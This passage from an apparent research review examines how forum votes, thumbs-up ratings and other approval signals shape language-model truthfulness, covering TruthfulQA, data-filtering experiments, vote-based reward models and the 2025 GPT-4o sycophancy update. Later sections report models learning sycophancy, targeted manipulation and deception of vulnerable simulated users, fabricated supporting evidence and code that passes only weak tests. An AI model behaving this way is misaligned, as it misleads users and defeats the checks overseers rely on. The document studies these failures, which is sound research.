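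An error can also affect more than the claim itself. A model that learns to treat a certain kind of page as reliable may treat new claims from similar pages as true. It may also learn a style of answering, such as always giving a short, definite reply, and use it on questions where it has little information.

### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that a model gives because that answer is likely in its training text. The paper contrasts this with errors a model makes because it hasn't learned a task well enough, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812. A better model would get the multiplication right, but a model that predicts human text better might repeat human misconceptions more often.

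TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. The researchers tested one set of questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always replying "No comment".

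The best model, a version of GPT-3 with an instruction that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. The gap was wider when answers also had to be informative, with the model at 21% and the person at 87%.

The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference, so odd wording doesn't explain most of the failures. The more likely cause is that the models imitate false claims in their training text. But the researchers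 inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not count how often each claim appeared there.

Reddit votes helped choose the training text of at least two of the model families tested, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Misconceptions are common all over the web, so this doesn't show that votes caused the false answers. UnifiedQA, a family pretrained on a different dataset, was generally more truthful, but it was also the least informative and differed in several other ways.

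### What TruthfulQA scores mean now

The finding that larger models are less truthful no longer holds. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reported that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even models with no training beyond pretraining seem to improve with size. Lin, Chua and Evans thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance, and models have improved a lot since.

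Some of these scores may reflect test-taking tricks. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They found that nearly all models did better on it than on the original, which suggests that models had not relied much on such tricks.

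In the new version, surface features still help distinguish true answers from false ones. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a program that uses only six such features, including length, hedging and negations. Again without the questions, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the pairs with the most revealing surface features left 476 of 790, and the program scored 52.2% on these. Fourteen models ranked in much the same order on the full and reduced sets (rank correlation 0.915), so the benchmark is better for comparing models than for measuring how truthful any one of them is.

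Because of these cues, a training data filter that selects pages written in a careful, hedged style might raise a model's TruthfulQA score without teaching it any more facts.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also found that the benchmark's true answers are longer and more hedged, while its false ones are shorter and more declarative. An existing classifier, built to judge whether one text supports another, favoured the false answers, scoring 0.311 where 0.5 is chance. Lin and colleagues wrote the reference answers themselves, so this isn't evidence about how wrong answers sound on forums. The same pattern there would make votes for confident answers dangerous.

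*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether a model has learned what is true or only what sounds true. The researchers first show the model claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then ask about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that relies on what sounds true will do badly. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between the two strategies instead of steadily improving, so versions of the same model saved at different times could get quite different results. An experiment on training data would need to test several versions before attributing a difference to the data.

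### Models trained on differently filtered pages

The DataComp-LM project provides the most direct evidence about a vote-based filter. Li and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each, changing only the positive examples for the filter. All four filters kept the top 10% of pages.

| Positive examples for the filter | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and popular ELI5 answers | 41.0 | 29.2 |
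| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit-linked pages (OpenWebText2) | 34.7 | 25.0 |

CORE is the average score on 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

The filter that used ELI5 had clearly the highest CORE score, but votes may not be the reason, since half of its examples came from OpenHermes. The filter built only on Reddit-linked pages had the lowest score of the filters. It also scored slightly below RefinedWeb, an existing dataset that uses simple rules instead of such a classifier and scored 36.9 at the same scale. Votes on links brought no visible benefit here, though other steps in preparing the text could explain the difference from RefinedWeb.

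The MMLU scores are harder to use because two of the four models did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues also say they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

Adding forum text directly didn't help the best dataset either. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange threads, scientific papers and code. This raised the CORE score from 23.7 to 25.9 for a model trained on a weaker web dataset, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for one trained on DCLM-Baseline. The results don't show how much of either change came from Stack Exchange.

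None of these scores shows whether a model avoids repeating misconceptions. MMLU measures knowledge, and a model can answer many biology questions correctly and still repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. CORE averages so many abilities, including common-sense reasoning, that a change in truthfulness could easily go unnoticed. A fair test would give models from the same filter comparison a set of misconception questions and check their full answers by hand.

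### Training without a filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering is necessary. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. Three used a single rule each and kept between 28% and 50% of the text. One applied all the rules used to build RefinedWeb and kept 13%. The last added the DataComp-LM classifier and removed duplicates, and kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

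Small models did better with filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. The strictest version was at a disadvantage because it contained only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, so the researchers increased it to 100 million. Large enough models still did better with the unfiltered text after enough training.

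This doesn't mean developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules at about 10^30 training calculations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs.

The main measure was prediction loss on general web text, educational web pages and synthetic articles. Loss is lower when a model predicts new text better. Three easy question-answering tests gave noisier results with roughly the same trends. Loss is a poor measure of truthfulness because a model also lowers it by correctly predicting people's mistakes.

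Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the sample. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models, and pages with their words in random order even helped. They suggest that a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" belong together from a scrambled sentence. Falsehoods are different because "The capital of France is Copenhagen" looks just like a useful sentence. The researchers expect a model trained on enough copies of it to learn the wrong capital.

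They argue that such text is rare. They searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords matching questions from four MMLU subjects, then had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer.

| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Contradicting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
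| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumber contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1, which is reassuring for textbook facts. But Mohri and colleagues chose subjects with rare keywords, and few people hold strong false beliefs about the details of medical genetics. The ratio could be very different for diets, vaccines or crime. The researchers call their study very brief and accept that a model trained on everything might learn some inaccuracies.

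### How much a filter can change an answer

Mohri and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of when filtering should help. They assume that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. Pages that closely resemble the question count for more. Their result for how a filter changes this share is equivalent to

odds of the right answer after filtering = odds before filtering × likelihood ratio

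Here the likelihood ratio compares the shares of correct and wrong pages about one question that the filter keeps.

| Relevant text that is correct before filtering | Filter's likelihood ratio | Relevant text that is correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.02 | 60.5% |
| 60% | 2 | 75% |
| 92% | 2 | 96% |
| 30% | 2 | 46% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 18% |

A ratio of 1.02, as for acceptance of the Java security answers, changes almost nothing. The 92% in the third row is the figure for medical genetics, where a filter has little left to improve. In the fourth row, most people are wrong, and the wrong answer remains more common even after a fairly good filter. A model that always gives its likeliest answer would therefore be wrong both before and after filtering. The likelihood ratio would have to be above 2.3 for the correct answer to become more common. If the filter's examples come from voters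 who share the misconception, as in the last row, filtering makes the wrong answer even more common.

A strict filter can also remove every page about an obscure question, right or wrong, and leave the model to guess. The formula may overstate the effect of scattered mistakes, since the experiments with contradictory answers suggest that some models favour the truth over random errors. The formula fits widespread misconceptions better.

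### Training on popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, come closer to testing what popularity does. They built pairs of training sets with 1.22 million tokens each from a million posts on Twitter (now X). They continued pretraining four small language models on these sets, then briefly trained each model to follow instructions.

The study defined "junk" in two ways. The engagement measure counted a post as junk if it was short (under 30 tokens) and popular, with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Its control posts were long and had no engagement. The content measure ignored popularity and relied on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, which labelled a post as junk if it was sensational, superficial or misleading, and as high quality if it was thoughtful or factually accurate. The model's labels matched human ones 76% of the time.

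The researchers also separated the effect of a tweet's popularity from that of its length. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, one of the four models, correctly answered hard grade-school science questions when told to reason step by step. It scored 77.2% before the extra training on tweets.

| How the researchers chose the posts | After control posts | After junk posts | Difference in points |
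|---|---|---|---|
| Popular and short | 72.1% | 57.2% | −14.9 |
| Popular only | 70.7% | 54.1% | −16.6 |
| Short only | 75.2% | 65.2% | −10.0 |
| Poor content | 76.6% | 67.7% | −8.9 |

The popularity of posts hurt the model's reasoning more than their shortness did, but shortness did more to hurt its ability to use long documents. With the content measure, scores recovered almost completely once a fifth of the training text came from the high-quality posts. With the engagement measure, they rose more gradually as the share of control posts grew. The effect also varied between models, with Qwen2.5 7B falling only from 88.0% to 83.5% on the same questions.

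Most of the wrong answers came from skipping reasoning steps. In 84% of Llama's failures after training on popular, short posts, it didn't reason at all before answering. When the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the gap between junk and control was only 4.6 points. Xing and colleagues didn't test for misconceptions, so these results don't show that popular posts taught the models false things.

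The damage looks more like a learned style of answering than a set of false beliefs. It was also hard to reverse. After ten times as much instruction training, the model was still 17.3 points below its original score.

A popular tweet differs greatly from a popular forum answer. People share tweets because they are funny or infuriating, and a tweet with no engagement may come from someone with no followers. Votes on Stack Exchange compare answers to the same question, and the highest-scoring answer is often a detailed explanation. Training on such answers could plausibly improve a model's reasoning. The experiment shows that choosing text by popularity can be harmful on one site, which is a good reason to test popularity on other sites.

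### Whether models learn which sources are reliable

Learning which sources make mistakes could partly protect a model against false text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) explains why predicting text might teach a model this. If false statements cluster in certain documents, detecting one helps the model predict the next. In a collection of news articles, 2.09% of the events that annotators were certain about had the label "false". The chance that two events from the same article were both false was 0.09%, about twice what it would be if they were unrelated, so one false event raises the chance that another in the same article is false from about 2% to about 4%.

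Labels of this type usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a "false" event may be an accurate report that something did not happen. The clustering of these events could therefore reflect articles about cancelled plans or denials. It is plausible that unreliable pages contain clusters of errors, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) also raises the possibility that training teaches a model whom to trust. To learn this from forum answers, the model would need some sign of reliability in the text. Developers who collect only the words of an answer usually leave out its score, its author's record and the comments beneath it. They could instead include the score beside each answer, and the model should then learn to give votes little weight if they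 carry little information about truth. Filtering by score doesn't allow that adjustment, because it removes the low-scoring answers before training.

Finished models prefer some named sources to others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories that had the same content but named different outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. It also reports similar tests with research papers and online shops. Several models strongly favoured particular sources, and telling them to ignore the source had little effect.

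Some of these preferences are sensible. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Others are superficial. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it saw the service's name, but 53% when it saw the service's X handle. Follower counts, the closest thing in the study to an approval signal, pushed some models toward sources with more followers and others toward sources with fewer. Because each pair of stories had the same content, we can't tell from this study whether trusting familiar sources makes models more accurate.

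### Familiar names and popular wrong answers

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, measured how closely a model's popularity judgments follow its training text. They used OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens. When the larger OLMo model judged which of two names was more popular, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with these counts, but only 0.308 among rarely mentioned names. Repetition clearly affects a model's popularity judgments, but judging a name popular is different from treating a false claim about it as true.

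In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Abdallah, Ali and colleagues tested whether familiarity leads models to wrong answers. They wrote four-option questions, keeping the correct answer the same while varying the popularity of the wrong ones. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, not votes. In the hardest version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one, and the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked one of the two most popular options 66% of the time. That figure would have been about 46% if its mistakes had been spread evenly over the wrong options, so its mistakes favored the more popular ones.

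Yet the famous names barely changed this model's accuracy, which was 31.2% with randomly chosen wrong options and 31.1% with popular ones. Llama 3 8B also stayed about the same, and Gemma 2 9B improved. Popularity seems to have affected which wrong answer these models chose more than how often they were wrong. Stronger models did lose accuracy with the popular options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and the reasoning model o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. Abdallah and colleagues stress that the wrong answers models chose were nearly always more popular than the right answer, but that figure adds no information because every wrong option in this version was more popular than the right answer.

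Models often chose wrong answers even to questions they had answered correctly without options. The researchers first asked five smaller models the questions with no options, then gave them the hardest multiple-choice version of those they had answered correctly. The models got only 52% of these right. The multiple-choice format itself may have caused some of the failures, since the researchers don't report how the same models did on the same questions with unpopular wrong options.

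### A direct test of votes against expert checks

No study covered here compares two otherwise identical models, one trained on highly voted answers and the other on expert-verified answers. Such an experiment would show whether errors that voters miss make a model less truthful. Researchers could run it by continuing the pretraining of a small model, as Xing and colleagues did.

To test how vote-selected text affects a model's truthfulness, researchers could collect forum questions that have several answers and ask experts who can't see the vote scores to check each answer against outside sources. They would train one copy of the model on the highest-scoring answer in each thread, another on an answer the experts had verified, and a third on an answer chosen at random. The answers would need to be similar in length, age and amount of hedging, or the models might differ for reasons unrelated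 to truth. They should also repeat each training run several times to show how much the results vary by chance.

The test should include rephrased questions about the same threads, to show whether the model learned particular false claims, and questions about misconceptions that appear nowhere in the new training text, to show whether it became less truthful in general. The researchers should also record how often each copy answers "I don't know", since a model can avoid false statements by giving less information.

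The main obstacle is the time the expert checks would take. If the highest-scoring answer is wrong in 20% of threads, experts would have to check 1,000 threads to find 200 in which the voters' choice was false. Xu's experts needed 15 to 30 minutes per question to compare two answers. At that rate, one expert would need 250 to 500 hours to check all 1,000 threads, and longer if the threads had more than two answers.

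Programming would be an easier place to start, because Chen and colleagues have already labelled 785 secure and 644 insecure Java answers. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the accepted answers and another on the secure ones, then ask both to write a program that connects safely to a server. They could check the programs against a standard list of insecure practices to see which copy writes code that accepts any certificate.

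## Training models directly on votes

Developers can use votes to filter a model's training text. They can also use votes to decide what to reward the model for, by marking the higher-scoring of two forum answers as the one people prefer. A popular wrong answer then becomes an example of what the model should write, whereas in pretraining it would be one page among billions.

### How two answers become a training signal

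The developer first trains a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a number, its reward. For each pair of answers to the same question, training adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = log(1 + e^(reward of the rejected answer − reward of the preferred answer))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the answer with more votes and 0.5 to the other. The difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the first answer is preferred, and the loss is log(1 + e^−1), or 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would correct the reward model more strongly.

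The formula doesn't depend on whether the preferred answer is true. If Qatar Living's users had upvoted the false reply about nine-month visas, training would have pushed its reward above the correct reply's.

The chatbot then writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. This step can turn a slight preference among voters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers sound confident, and the reward model scores those slightly higher than otherwise equal hesitant ones. If the developer keeps the best of every four otherwise equal answers, 94% of those kept will sound confident, because a hesitant answer is kept only when all four are hesitant. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the effect. Still,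 Reddit readers' slight dislike of hedging could have a larger effect through a reward model than it has on Reddit.

### Anthropic's formula for Stack Exchange

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tried vote-based pairs on a large scale in 2021. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave each Stack Exchange answer a score:

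score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with 10 upvotes scored 3, or 4 if the asker had accepted it, and an answer with 100 upvotes scored 7. Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. The researchers paired differently scored answers to the same question, which gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

Only the order of the two scores mattered. The rounding removed pairs with similar vote counts, such as 50 and 60 upvotes, but at low counts a single vote could make one answer "better" than another. The researchers describe no correction for an answer's age. In the Mathematics pairs discussed earlier, the older answer scored higher about two thirds of the time, so many of Anthropic's labels may partly reflect timing.

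The training data also included 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, labelled by upvotes, and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia. In each Wikipedia pair, the preferred text was the version of a section after an editor had undone suspected vandalism. These pairs come closer than upvotes to checking truth, because vandalism includes deliberate falsehoods.

After this warm-up, the researchers trained the reward models on smaller datasets, such as people's choices between two summaries. They found that the warm-up let large models learn from fewer of these examples. But a warm-up that used only the pairwise loss usually made the models worse. It helped consistently only when the models also learned to predict the words of the preferred texts. The researchers suspected that the pairwise loss alone taught the models trivial features, such as length.

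The follow-up tests covered summaries, common sense and moral judgements. None measured whether a model could pick the true answer from a forum thread, so they don't show whether it learned anything about truth from the votes.

### Correcting for an answer's age

Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford addressed the timing problem in Stanford Human Preferences (2023), a dataset of 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit boards. They kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was no older than the other. A comment that overtakes an older one has won despite having less time to collect votes. (One list on the dataset's page states this rule backwards, but the description of the data fields confirms it.)

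In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs, one answer in each pair is better, meaning that voters would prefer it if both had the same exposure. The better answer came first in 100 pairs and gets the higher score in 90 of them. It came second in the other 100 and gets the higher score in only 60. Votes identify the better answer in 150 of the 200 pairs, or 75%. The rule keeps only the 70 pairs in which the later answer wins, and that answer is the better one in 60 of them, or 86%. This makes the labels more accurate but discards 130 pairs.

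Under this rule, the preferred comment is almost always the later one, so a reward model could learn to recognise late comments, for instance from phrases like "as others have said".

The Stanford team also required a score of at least 10 for posts and at least 2 for comments. Reddit starts each comment at 1, so a score of 2 means one more upvote than downvotes. The team left out edited posts and comments by moderators, deleted users or the person who had asked, and collected at most 50 comments per post. Because of the minimum comment score, even the rejected comment in each pair was one that readers had liked on balance, so the dataset has no examples of answers with more downvotes than upvotes.

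A language model trained on these pairs predicted which comment voters preferred 72–73% of the time overall and 65–80% of the time on individual boards. Guessing would be right half the time. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, votes on two of the same boards matched experts' choices about 62% of the time. A reward model that matched votes 73% of the time would match the experts only about 56% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated to the voters' mistakes. It could do better if training averaged out some of the voters' random errors.

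The Stanford team warn that the preferred comment is "not necessarily the more factual one", since most comments cite no sources. They name r/AskHistorians as an exception, but it supplied less than 1% of the pairs. They also acknowledge that Reddit users can see a comment's score before voting, which the timing rule can't correct for.

*VPO* (2024) describes a method that uses both comments' vote scores to estimate how strongly people prefer one over the other. A label that records only the winner treats a win by 11 votes to 10 like a win by 200 to 3. The method also takes at most five pairs from each post so that busy threads don't dominate.

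Length is another problem. *Data Checklist* (2024) reports that, in the Stanford dataset, the relative lengths of the two comments provide some information about which was preferred that the rest of the text does not, though the rest of the text is also useful. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that rewards were strongly correlated with length in an experiment that included a reward model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) later summarized that work, reporting that the chatbot trained with the Stack Exchange reward model produced long answers of lower quality.

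### What developers use instead

Researchers still use forum votes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses four boards from the Stanford dataset, and Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* is a larger successor that includes Stack Exchange. But recent preference data often comes from people or models that judge answers specifically for training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a public collection of human judgements across many tasks and languages. The older UltraFeedback dataset contains GPT-4's ratings of answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

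Companies also combine several kinds of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a model on ideal responses written by people or other models. The company then rewards the model according to many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The listed signals do not include forum votes, and the closest equivalent is ChatGPT's thumbs-up button.

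### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

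OpenAI's tests before the release also relied on user approval. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about how approval affects a model's factual accuracy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and published no figures on how much the thumbs-up data contributed or whether the model made more factual errors. A sycophantic model will probably endorse some of its users' false beliefs, but outsiders can't tell from the account how often that happened.

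### Hearts mixed with expert ratings

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a similar experiment at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would mark a message with a heart. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, trained on the judgements of expert raters. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

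| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. With the larger weight on hearts, the chatbot became more cheerful and started ending conversations for no reason, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. With the smaller weight, the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes and only a slight loss of helpfulness. Expert ratings therefore kept the side effects small as long as hearts had little weight.

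Han and colleagues found that the heart-based reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users had given some answers hearts because they seemed correct. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They didn't measure the accuracy of the three chatbots.

### Simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for approval makes models less truthful. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to these sources. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

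The researchers trained each model on the versions that most of the characters preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o then checked texts based on 1,024 new sources for each task. It flagged sales pitches that might deceive customers, and speeches and posts with numbers that weren't in the source.

| Task and model | Flagged before training | After training on preferred texts | After training on texts and comments |
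|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The largest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where El and Zou report 188.6% more disinformation. About 49 posts were flagged instead of 17, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. Qwen's posts also became more popular, winning 57.5% of comparisons against posts from the untrained model. But Llama's posts became more popular too, winning about 52%, while fewer of them contained unsupported numbers. For sales pitches, the increases amount to five or fewer.

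The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the characters only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, unsupported numbers didn't increase on average in campaign speeches, and they increased in only one of four cases in social media posts. The check for unsupported numbers misses false claims that contain no numbers and flags true numbers that come from elsewhere.

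El and Zou also showed real people sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so training with the simulated audience also made the pitches more persuasive to humans. The test didn't measure whether people noticed false claims.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else.

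### How forum voters differ

El and Zou's simulated users saw only the two posts they were choosing between, so they couldn't check an invented number against the article. El and Zou note that real people could use outside knowledge to penalise fabricated claims. Forum voters sometimes do this by downvoting an answer or correcting it in a comment.

Chat users usually judge an answer alone, in a private conversation, on a question they didn't know the answer to. They may reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. Most voters on a forum are strangers to the asker, so flattering the asker should help an answer less. A model trained on public votes also has less opportunity to learn which individuals are easy to manipulate. Results from thumbs-up buttons and simulated audiences may therefore overstate how much flattery and manipulation a model would learn from forum votes.

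Forum voters have their own weaknesses, since they can see earlier votes and often read only the top answers. Even knowledgeable voters can't help when a reward model trained on their archived votes scores new answers that no forum user has read. If a chatbot learns to give a kind of false answer that the reward model scores highly, no voter is there to downvote it.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

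Besides using approval, developers can check answers against sources, run code or ask experts. The clearest evidence on what difference a check makes comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. One reward model came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. For programs, the models were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because programmers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

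People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, with three minutes per question and ten per program. They didn't know which answers came from a trained model.

| Training reward | Increase in answers people approved | Wrong answers people approved, before training | Wrong answers people approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
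| Two easy programming tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often than before, but people accepted far more of the wrong ones. The question-answering models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence. One wrong program passed all four tests a judge wrote for it but only 26.8% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues then rewarded the models only for choosing the correct answer or passing every test. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less than before, but overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the models were not rewarded for explaining their answers well, and people were often unsure. This is a reason to keep some reward for approval, since a correct answer is of little use to someone who can't follow the explanation.

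The programming results also show that a weak check can fail in the same way as a vote. Suppose a developer adds an accuracy score from a check to an approval score, each between 0 and 1. A true answer that people find dull might get 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, while a false one that they like gets 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. But if the check misses the error, the false answer gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so training favours errors that the check can't detect.

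Developers could instead use approval only to choose between answers that have passed a check. Han and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. For forum data, a developer could take the Java answers that Chen and colleagues labelled secure and use votes only to pick the one that explains the code best. None of the experiments covered here combined forum votes with a check for factual accuracy, so it is unknown how much doing so would improve truthfulness.
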